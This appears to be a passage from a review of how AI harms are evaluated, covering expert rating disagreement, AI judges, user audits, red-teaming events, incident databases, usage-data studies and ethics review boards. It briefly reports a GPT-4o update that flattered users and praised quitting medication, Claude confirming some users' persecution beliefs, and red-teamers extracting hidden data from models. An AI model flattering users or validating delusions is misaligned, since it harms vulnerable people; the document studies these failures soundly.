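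*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) separates these possibilities by checking whether two judges rank answers in the same order, whether their scores match, and whether one is consistently more lenient. Researchers can correct for leniency by subtracting each judge's average from that judge's scores. That wouldn't fix C's boundary ratings, because someone who gives nearly every answer a 2 provides almost no information about which answers are better.

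### The reasons the psychiatrists gave

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist after the ratings. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and usually passed it if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold answer may lead the user to close the chat and never try again. Psychiatrist C stressed that advice that suits one culture may be wrong for another. Since a chatbot has no access to a user's background, C gave high marks for boundaries only when it reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A thought it was enough for the chatbot to recommend professional help and not claim to be giving therapy.

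The wording of the scale probably made this disagreement larger. A 2 was for an answer that had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 was for one that stated the chatbot's role clearly and recommended professional care where needed. An answer that recommended a doctor, gave no diagnosis and didn't mention that the chatbot was an AI fits neither description. If the researchers had asked separately whether the chatbot disclosed that it was an AI and whether it recommended a professional, A and C might have agreed on both points. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters.

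The harm ratings are harder to interpret. On the printed scale, a 5 means an answer has no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores on the two harm factors apparently mean that C saw the least harm and B the most. Jafari and colleagues, however, conclude that C saw the most harm, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. If C read the scale backwards, some of the disagreement came from that mistake. Either way, these scores don't support the idea that one consistent outlook explains all of C's ratings.

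The psychiatrists also described shared difficulties. Psychiatrist A pointed out that telling someone he is fine may feel supportive now but delay his treatment for years. Psychiatrist B said that there is no objective test for a good response. B had to imagine who was receiving each answer, and knew that the others might be imagining someone else.

### The case against averaging

Jafari and colleagues argue that developers should not average such ratings. The average of A's 4 and C's 2 is 3. On their scale, a 3 describes a partial disclaimer in a somewhat bossy answer, which neither psychiatrist thought they were reading. A model trained on these averages would learn a compromise that nobody had chosen or defended. The compromise also affects some people more than others, because strict disclaimers may protect a user who relies on the chatbot too much but drive away one who has no other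 source of help.

The researchers doubt that longer training would help, because if the psychiatrists talked until they agreed, their ratings might reflect pressure to conform more than independent judgement. The researchers instead want specialists to state their approach before rating, and developers to keep the different ratings separate. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to the specialists whose approach suits its callers. If specialists strongly disagreed about an answer, that would be a reason to have a person review that kind of case.

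Three raters are very few for such a broad conclusion. Each approach had only one representative, so we can't tell whether the ratings reflect a school of psychiatry or one psychiatrist's habits. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so we don't know how often each psychiatrist would have contradicted their own rating. The psychiatrists also explained their ratings afterwards, and people can give coherent reasons for choices they made haphazardly. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof and want others to repeat the study with more experts.

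Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that the researchers also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, and that their ratings of safety, empathy and correctness were almost evenly split. This makes it less likely that the three raters were unusual. But an informal poll can't show how many distinct views psychiatrists hold, or whether they would have agreed more with better instructions.

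In the same article, Jafari says that averaging experts' scores won't reveal the truth, whether there are 3, 10 or 1,000 experts. That is correct, but averaging more experts' scores can make the result more reliable. If further psychiatrists resembled these three, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that averaging the scores of 11 would give a reliability of 0.80 overall, and that ratings of boundaries would need 42 psychiatrists to reach the same level. These averages would dependably measure what psychiatrists think on average. That may be good enough for discarding the worst answers, which people with different principles may still all reject, but it is a poor way to decide whether every answer needs a disclaimer.

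### Narrower questions

Specialists agreed much more in a study of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had language models play the users in 90 conversations with chatbots. Three clinicians from a rotating group of six rated each conversation on five aspects of safety. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.147 for the three psychiatrists across all factors. The three clinicians gave the same rating in about 75% of the 450 cases and three different ratings in only one.

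The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked clearly and directly about suicidal thoughts when it should have. Fixed rules then turned the completed form into a rating. The clinicians also saw whole conversations, whereas the psychiatrists had seen single answers. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the test itself, attributes some of the agreement to narrower questions and a set order for answering them.

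The form also settled in advance some of what A and C had disputed. A chatbot that fails to mention that it is an AI counts as "suboptimal" with a low potential for harm, so the clinicians only had to notice the omission. They also received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations, and all of them worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less. The high agreement shows that trained people can apply these rules consistently, but it doesn't show that chatbots that follow the rules prevent suicides.

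### Where laypeople's judgements of harm diverge

Laypeople also disagree about harm, and *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gives a better idea of where they disagree. In it, 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. The researchers deliberately included many borderline requests.

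Raters disagreed most about requests of medium to fairly high harmfulness. One such request was for the objects that the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. A nurse, a novelist or a person in danger might send this request, and a rater has to guess who did.

Requests involving harm to children, self-harm or crime tended to get higher harmfulness ratings, and those involving psychological or social harm tended to get lower ones. This is worrying because many remote effects are psychological or social. But a single harmfulness score, like Pew's question about concern, can't show whether people thought psychological harm was rarer or less serious.

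The content of the requests explained about 27% of the variance in the ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Most of the variation was between requests, which limited what traits could explain. Still, two people of the same age, education and politics could easily rate a request very differently, so a developer can't capture the range of opinion just by recruiting a demographically balanced panel.

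Raters may also be answering different questions. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked 637 people how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful other people would find them. The ratings for other people were higher. If a form doesn't specify whose harm counts, two people can give different scores without disagreeing.

### Ratings without the user's circumstances

Researchers can test B's worry about imagining a different user. Kempermann and colleagues did so in the study described earlier, with an AI model as the rater. In one of their examples, someone asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the chatbot suggests smaller portions and a moderate calorie deficit. This advice is sensible for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

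Professionals in health care and finance wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, taking into account such things as debt, illness and isolation. Averaged over the three chatbots in the study, the AI rater's safety scores out of 7, without and with these profiles, were:

| | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
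| Financial advice | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

Without a profile, the rater was slightly too strict for the users best able to cope with bad advice and far too lenient for those least able to. Adding five facts about the most vulnerable users to their questions raised the scores from about 3 to nearly 4, but still left a gap of about a point.

Users were good at recognising which facts mattered. Of the five facts they said they would be most likely to mention, an average of 4.5 were also in the professionals' top five on health questions, and 3.75 on financial questions. But the researchers had given them a list of 14 facts to rank. In the Oxford trial, where people had no list, they often left out symptoms that the chatbot needed.

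Because nobody has checked this AI rater against specialists, the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. A useful next step would be to give several psychiatrists the same patient history with each answer. If their ratings moved closer together, they had probably been making predictions about different people. Any remaining disagreement would more likely come from their principles.

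### AI judges compared with specialists

Specialists are expensive, so developers increasingly have a language model do the rating. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this practice. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each chose the better answer in 25 pairs from their own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

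| Who agreed with whom | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and specialists | 68% | 64% |
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay users | 80% | 80% |

If both answers are equally likely to win, 64% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.28, and the dietitians' 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.50.

The specialists' comments help explain the gap. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it used a few vague symptoms to tell someone what condition they probably had. GPT-4 often missed such problems and preferred answers with more detail, while the specialists worried that too much detail would overwhelm a patient. The researchers suspect that GPT-4's judgments were closer to those of lay users because developers mostly train models on lay people's preferences.

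GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer AI judges have come closer to specialists on some tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that agreement between AI judges and experts, where measured, was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. In the suicide-risk study by Bentley and colleagues, an AI judge using the same form as the clinicians reached an alpha of 0.81 with their consensus, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians themselves. This doesn't show that the AI is a better judge than a clinician, because a consensus has less random error than one person's ratings and is therefore easier to agree with.

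*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three AI judges on answers to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than the best single judge. Agreement was nearly perfect (0.97) on whether a chatbot had failed to refer the user to help, but only 0.34 on whether it had embellished what the user said. A referral is either present or absent in the text, whereas recognising embellishment requires a judge to understand the delusion and how the answer adds to it.

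An AI judge may also share the weaknesses of the model it is rating, especially if both learned from similar data. High average agreement with specialists can hide this problem if the few answers on which the judge and the specialists disagree are the dangerous ones.

### What specialist training improves

Specialist training most clearly helps people notice errors. The dietitians and psychologists recognised errors in their fields that GPT-4 missed. Lay users agreed with GPT-4 more often than the specialists did, so they may well have missed many of these errors too. Earlier experiments with medical answers also found that laypeople rarely spot errors.

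How much training improves prediction depends on the field. Pharmacists can rely on dosing rules for blood thinners because researchers have studied many thousands of patients. Psychiatrists have much less evidence to rely on. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance, even though they had far more information than a few lines of text. For rare or unfamiliar harms, specialists may know what usually goes wrong but be unable to predict when it will happen.

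None of these studies shows that training makes specialists better at weighing harms against benefits. Training can teach them what an illness or a treatment is like, but A and C were both experienced psychiatrists and still disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters. Research could establish how many users a strict disclaimer protects and how many it drives away. How many lost users would be too many is a different kind of question, and patients and their families have at least as much reason to be asked about it as psychiatrists do.

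## Harms found by users of deployed systems

Users ask chatbots about things that no researcher thought of, and they sometimes notice problems that the developer's tests missed. Specialists who rate a chatbot's answers can find faults only in the answers that researchers show them.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it praised absurd business plans and congratulated people on giving up their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead.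 The users who raised the alarm were comparing their conversations with other people's, whereas the trial measured what users liked, which is unlikely to reveal flattery.

### How users audit a system

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) examined 15 cases in which people investigated a system they were using, such as a search engine, a review site or a translation service. These were audits in a looser sense than Brundage and colleagues use, because the users had neither an agreed standard nor the company's files.

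The best-known case concerns the software Twitter used to crop photographs for previews. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before introducing it. In September 2020 a user tweeted that Zoom, the video-call service, seemed to have trouble recognising a colleague with darker skin. He attached a wide screenshot of them both, and Twitter's preview cut the colleague out.

He then mirrored the picture, so the two men swapped sides, and got the same result. Other people tested their own pictures. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the software might be selecting McConnell's red tie over Obama's blue one, so a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried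 cartoon characters and dogs. An engineering lead at Twitter told them that the software did not use facial recognition, which ruled out one explanation. Newspapers reported the story, and Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping and give users more control over it.

Shen and colleagues divide this process into four phases: someone notices a problem, tells others about it, works with them to explain and test it, and sometimes gets it fixed. The testing phase is prone to exaggeration. If software picked at random between two faces, one of them white, one in 32 people who tried five pairs of pictures would see it choose the white face every time. Among 1,000 people, about 31 would see this, and their posts would be the ones that spread. When Twitter analysed the software in 2021, it found a bias towards white people, but only a 4% departure from equal treatment. Users were right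 about the direction of the bias, but their most striking examples made it look much larger than it was.

The attention an audit gets is a poor guide to the quality of its evidence. Small-business owners suspected that Yelp, a review site, hid favourable reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's own forums, got a lot of publicity and went to court, but their case failed for lack of scientific evidence. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site still calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could confirm this by trying it, but few people heard about it because guests had no way to talk to each other on the site. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1.

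One example can be enough to show a fault, as when Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as gorillas. Nobody had to show how often this happened, because it should never happen. But some faults appear only when many results are compared, and most users who see one odd result will not make that comparison. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, searched for her own name and saw an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record. To find out whether this was discrimination, she had to search for many names more common among Black people and many more common among white people, and compare the results statistically.

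### A tool for lay auditors

In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) tried to make this kind of comparison possible for people without technical training. They built a tool called IndieLabel and tested it on Perspective API, which scores how toxic online comments are. News sites use Perspective API to flag comments for moderators or to reject them automatically.

Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the procedure. A lay auditor first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range of toxicity, with extra ones near the point where Perspective starts to count a comment as toxic. In about 30 seconds, the tool then learns to predict how she would rate thousands of others. It uses collaborative filtering, which film services use for recommendations. It finds people who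 labelled Perspective's training data and whose ratings resemble hers, then uses their ratings of other comments to predict hers.

She then picks a topic, and the tool shows her comments where Perspective's scores differ from those predicted for her. She reads some of these comments, selects the ones that show a problem, and explains in a report to the developer why she thinks Perspective scored them wrongly. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

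Seventeen people without technical training used an auditing tool to examine Perspective, a system that scores the toxicity of comments. They found problems that experts had already documented, along with some that had received little attention. For example, they found Perspective too lenient towards hateful comments that avoid obvious insults and too strict about slurs reclaimed by the groups they targeted. The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when the writer meant it as an insult, while others thought nobody should use the word at all. Developers can use the tool to find such disagreements, though not to resolve them.

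A study of seventeen people can show that lay audits are possible, but not how reliable they are. Each disagreement it records is between Perspective's rating and a prediction of the auditor's rating, so the auditor has to read the comments to check whether she actually disagrees. The predictions will probably be least accurate for auditors whose views few of the original labellers shared, and these auditors may have the most to report.

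Lay auditing is harder with chatbots because often only the user knows what an answer was for. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system that collects people's ordinary conversations with language models, along with what they were trying to do and whether they thought it worked. A community can then look for patterns in its members' successes and failures. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a project with educators in Hawai‘i, notes that earlier tools mostly help individual users and that researchers have paid less attention to specific communities and the harms they experience. For example, a teacher in Honolulu may notice a mistake about Hawaiian history that a tester elsewhere would miss.

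### Public tests, incident databases and flaw reports

Organisers can also invite the public to look for faults. In 2021 Twitter offered rewards to people who found biases in its cropping software. Lam, Pan and colleagues note in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that some of the successful entries came from people with no expertise in machine learning.

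In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models, according to the organisers' *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* report (2024). They attempted 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, and judges accepted about 2,700 of the conversations as successes. One student got a chatbot to agree that 9 + 10 = 21. A success shows that a determined person can produce a fault, but not how often it happens to people who aren't trying or whether it hurts anyone.

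Incident databases record events in which an AI system harmed or nearly harmed someone. The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, has more than 1,000 entries. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group reports about the same event. Developers planning a product can look up how similar ones have failed. But because most entries begin as news, the database over-represents sudden, dramatic harms with a known cause. If a man had a stroke after halving his blood thinner on a chatbot's advice, the database would not include it unless someone knew about the advice.

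A flaw report describes a fault that has caused or could cause harm. Software security has well-established rules for such reports, but AI does not. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that when he found a flaw in a model, he would write a paper and put it online. It wasn't clear whom he should tell when the flaw also affected every company that had built a product on the model. Other speakers warned that the law gives less protection to people who test AI systems for bias or harmful answers than to people who test software for security holes.

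*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct, which would make it easier for companies to reproduce a problem and judge its urgency. Developers would accept reports about more than security and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A shared system would send each report to everyone it affects, including other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

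The standard form would address a problem that companies already have. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), people who work on AI products said it was hard to recruit suitable users as auditors and to turn their reports into something a team could act on. Even so, some user-led audits have made major technology companies change or stop using an algorithm, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023).

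### Harms that nobody reports

The number of reports about a system depends on several things besides how much harm it does:

reports = N × h × d × r

where N is the number of users, h is the share of them who are harmed, d is the share of those who notice, and r is the share of those who report it. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about their medicines and it harms one in 1,000. If a tenth of those people notice and a twentieth of those report it, there will be five reports. Another chatbot with as many users harms half as many people, but a fifth of them notice, and a prominent button leads a fifth of those to report it. It gets 20 reports. A reader of an incident database would think the safer chatbot was the more dangerous one.

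The people who report harms are often not typical users either. In nine of the 15 cases that Shen and colleagues collected, the person who started the investigation was a researcher, a programmer or someone else who worked in technology. Shen and colleagues also began with well-known cases, so their collection provides little evidence about complaints that led to nothing.

Users rarely report some harms, so a company that relied on complaints would hear little about them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it might weaken people's grip on reality or their control over their own choices. For example, Claude confirmed some users' belief that others were persecuting them, and wrote complete personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000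 conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these harms.

A single user can't report a harm that appears only when different users' results are compared, such as the inconsistent advice in the Oxford trial. Even users who find a real pattern usually can't discover its cause. Twitter's users tested the software from outside by changing the ties and backgrounds in photos, whereas professional auditors with confidential access could have examined the software itself.

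### A pilot with Claude's usage data

A company that runs a chatbot knows how many conversations took place, and its records include those that nobody complained about. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) reports a pilot in which three outside groups studied such records: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Each group had its own sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes that no AI company had previously let outsiders run and publish independent studies of its usage data.

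The researchers wrote questions, such as whether the user and Claude had misunderstood each other, and Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample. Anthropic's software counted the answers to multiple-choice questions and used the answers to open-ended ones to group similar conversations into clusters. The researchers received the counts and a short description of each cluster, but never saw a conversation.

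In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford group (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 56% of the tasks they could assess in people's conversations with Claude were at least "consequential", meaning they affected other people, were hard to undo or could be costly. Anthropic summarizes this as over half of Claude conversations, but 34% of conversations contained no task to assess, so the share of all conversations is probably closer to 37%. About 24% of conversations about legal and financial matters were in the highest-stakes category, where mistakes could have severe consequences.

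People were more careful when more was at stake, using Claude's output unchanged in 13% of the highest-stakes conversations compared with 21% of the lowest-stakes ones. About half of all conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding, and users tried to resolve it in 79% of those cases. Friction is useful for studying which problems people notice, but it is a poor measure of harm. A misunderstanding may lead to a better contract, and bad advice causes no friction if the user accepts it.

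These figures depend on Claude's judgement of what happened in each conversation. To check it, Shao and colleagues labelled ten public conversations for each question and compared their labels with a smaller Claude model's answers. The two agreed 56% of the time at first, so the researchers reworded the questions until the model's answers matched all the labels. But a model that is right 75% of the time would still get all ten right about once in 18 attempts, and the researchers had used the same ten conversations to improve the wording. The public conversations were also more casual than typical Claude conversations, and Anthropic reports that some questions that worked on them gave misleading results on its own data.

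Claude may also find problems that aren't there. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a fault in every conversation, Claude will name one, however small. Claude also tends to assume the worst in its descriptions, and can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises against using the clusters to estimate how common a harm is. Counts from multiple-choice questions are better for that, if "nothing notable" is an option.

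Anthropic kept the right to review the studies for accuracy and for material that could compromise users' privacy, help people break its rules, or reveal its confidential information. Otherwise the researchers could publish what they liked, including findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of each group's clusters, covering 3% to 4.3% of the conversations, and told the researchers why. It says it withheld descriptions of how people got around Claude's safeguards but shared most of what it found about misuse. Shao and colleagues describe the missing conversations more broadly, as ones that broke Anthropic's usage policies. Anthropic also removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters.

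This is more freedom than companies usually give outsiders, but Anthropic still chose the three groups, all of which it already knew, and paid for the analysis. It has published the data the groups received, so other researchers can check the groups' calculations, but nobody outside the company can check whether Claude classified the conversations correctly or what the removed clusters contained.

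The privacy protections also limit which harms outsiders can find. Anthropic asked specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results, and they couldn't, partly because the software drops any cluster with too few conversations or users. Anthropic plans to raise this minimum substantially. If severe cases of the kind Sharma and colleagues studied occur in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 contains fewer than 250 of them. If these cases are divided among several kinds of harm, some kinds could fall below the minimum and be left out of the results.

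The samples also left out business customers and companies that build their own products on Claude. Because the studies did not follow anyone over time, they can't show whether someone who asked Claude about a contract later ended up in court.

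## Review by ethics boards, public panels and government institutes

The researchers who studied Claude's usage data could publish what they found, but Anthropic didn't have to act on it. Some institutions have more power. A university ethics board can forbid a study, and a funder can withhold its money. Most of these bodies act before any harm has happened, so they have to predict it. How well they predict it depends on what they are allowed to consider, who their members are and what information they can see.

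| Body | What it judges | Who judges | What they see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research ethics board | Risks to people in a study | Scientists, a non-scientist and an outsider | The study plan and consent forms | The study |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Risks of AI research to society | Professors from many fields | A grant proposal and a statement of its risks | Nothing directly, but they advise the funder |
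| Ethics review at the NeurIPS conference | Ethical problems in finished papers | Ethics advisers | The paper | Publication at the conference, through the organisers |
| Citizens' jury | A question its organisers choose | Members of the public | Briefings from experts | Nothing |
| Government AI institute | What AI models can do and how well their safeguards work | Technical specialists | The model, sometimes before release | Usually nothing |

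### The rule on long-range effects

In the United States, an institutional review board (a research ethics board) must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require each board to have at least five members, including at least one whose main concerns are non-scientific and at least one from outside the institution. The board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it, and can halt it later if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials can't overrule a rejection.

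To approve a study, the board must find its risks to participants reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge it may produce. But under section 46.111 of the regulations, the board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among these risks.

The rule excludes fewer remote effects than it may seem to. Suppose researchers test a medical chatbot on volunteers. If its advice might lead a volunteer to skip a screening and die of cancer ten years later, the board should count that risk, because the study itself created it. The board should not count the risk that the results might encourage hospitals to replace nurses with chatbots. Harm to a volunteer's family during the study is neither clearly counted nor clearly excluded. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health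 department, recommends in *The protection of non subjects from research harm* that boards try to minimise risks to such bystanders, and says that many boards already consider them.

One argument for the rule is that a board free to consider political effects could block a study because members disliked the possible findings. Members would also have to predict how other people will use new knowledge, which is often what Greaves calls a complex case.

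Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that many ethics boards won't review an AI project that doesn't directly involve human subjects. This excludes much of what people worry about in AI. A team that trains a face-recognition system on public photographs may never go before a board, even though the police could later arrest someone because of a false match. That person has far more at stake than a volunteer who fills in a questionnaire.

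### How consistently boards decide

Boards can disagree even within their mandate. For *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), Green and colleagues submitted one low-risk study, designed to qualify for a quick review, to boards at 43 sites of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Ten boards gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, one exempted it from review, and one rejected it as too risky. Two of these boards picked at random would have treated the study the same way only about 56% of the time.

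Most of this disagreement was about how thoroughly to review the study, not whether to allow it. But twelve boards asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, so some boards also predicted the risks poorly.

Federal rules now require most studies that involve several American institutions to rely on a single board. This saves a lot of work, but it hides disagreement between boards, because researchers no longer find out when another board would have decided differently. In *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, Morton (2021) observed ethics committees considering 17 applications, and notes that few studies have closely examined how reviewers reach their decisions.

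### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020, scholars at Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review to consider the effects that the federal rule leaves out. The review has no legal authority, so its founders arranged for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, to withhold certain research grants until applicants had completed it. Applicants have usually not settled on their data and methods at that stage, and the requirement also applies to researchers who would never volunteer for an ethics discussion.

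The process has five steps:

1. Applicants write a statement of at least a page about the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They explain which principles researchers in their field should follow to reduce these risks, and how their own design applies them.
2. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund on merit and passes them to the review panel.
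3. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals.
4. Applicants whose projects cause little concern pass, with comments. The others must reply, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or decides that it can't recommend the project.
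5. The institute receives the recommendation and makes the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed six large proposals and 35 small ones. It required replies from the applicants for all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. The discussions may have fixed the problems, or the panel may have been too easily satisfied.

One large project was to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. It also worried that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled might learn to focus on those who were easiest to keep and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The panel raised these remote effects early enough for the applicants to act on them. The applicants promised to design the tutor for classrooms with a teacher present, to test it with diverse groups, and to consult experts on educational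 equity about the reward.

The panel secured much weaker commitments from a team developing sensors to detect stress at work. It worried that employers or repressive governments would use the sensors for surveillance. The researchers first responded with plans to protect their own data, then promised to explain the design's privacy features in all their papers. The panel accepted this, although a company could copy the sensor without following the papers.

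Panellists raised risks that the applicants hadn't mentioned in 26 of the 35 small proposals, most often harm to particular groups of people. Outsiders can therefore notice potential harms that researchers overlook in their own work, although nobody has checked how many of these would have occurred. Bernstein and colleagues had two people sort the risks into themes, and their labels agreed almost perfectly, with an average kappa of 0.96. This measures only agreement about what the comments said, and a different panel might have raised other concerns.

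Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. *Ethics and society review*, the version of the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports that 58% felt the process had influenced their project's design, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. The figure was 67% among those who had to reply to the panel, but that was only four of six people. In interviews with 16 researchers, four could name a specific change they had made, and one had changed the main research question.

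All the survey respondents were willing to go through the review again. Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape, according to *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences). But the respondents may have been unusually sympathetic to the review. Their projects had passed it, some had applied partly because of it, and nobody had asked about their attitudes beforehand.

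One applicant, a medical researcher, complained that the panel raised ethical issues but didn't help decide whether the benefits outweighed the possible harms.

Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation in a letter that the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, by November 2024. Bias came up in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. One team developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel wanted stronger safeguards than the team had proposed. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, the researchers concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily returned to the panel for more help. The panel then began developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

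Other funders have used a similar procedure. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants to this European Union research programme filled in an ethics checklist, and how two or more outside experts then screened most of the successful proposals in one of its main grant schemes.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Panels of professors take a lot of time. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, tried a quicker approach by requiring authors to discuss the good and bad effects of their work in their papers. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of papers effectively declined to give one, for example by writing "not applicable". The organisers had allowed this for very theoretical work. The longest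 statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

In their broader impact statements, authors used words meaning "positive" an average of 4.6 times and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. These counts probably understate how favourable the statements were, because a phrase such as "no negative effects" adds to the second count. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 statements and found that some listed only benefits. In others, authors described any effect on society as an unpredictable side effect, or said that it depended on how people used the method.

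Authors know their methods better than any outside panel, but they had little reason to volunteer bad news about a paper they wanted the conference to accept. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a small survey in which researchers saw the compulsory statement as a burden, and most spent less than two hours on it. The authors also worked in a narrow range of places: two-thirds of the papers had an author at a North American institution, and only three had one at an African institution. In 2021 the conference replaced the statement with a checklist that asks, among other things, whether authors have discussed possible negative effects.

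NeurIPS also had a separate ethics review that could block papers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that in 2020 the conference sent 13 papers to ethics advisers, rejected four, and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic data. Only papers with strong technical reviews went to the advisers, so the conference would probably have accepted the four if nobody had raised ethical concerns. However, the authors had already finished the research and could still publish it elsewhere.

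### Citizens who hear from experts

A public panel can bring in people who have no stake in getting a project approved. In a citizens' jury, organisers recruit a small group that roughly reflects the population. Experts brief the members and answer their questions, and the members then discuss the issue and vote.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors considered AI systems for diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors with patients, screening job applicants and deciding which offenders to send to a rehabilitation programme. For each use, they had to choose between more accurate systems that couldn't explain their decisions and less accurate ones that could.

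The jurors preferred accuracy over explanations in the two medical cases but considered an explanation at least as important in the other two. An explanation can help a rejected job applicant do better next time and can help people detect bias, whereas a stroke patient mostly needs the right diagnosis. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the public may care less about explanations in medicine than professionals often assume.

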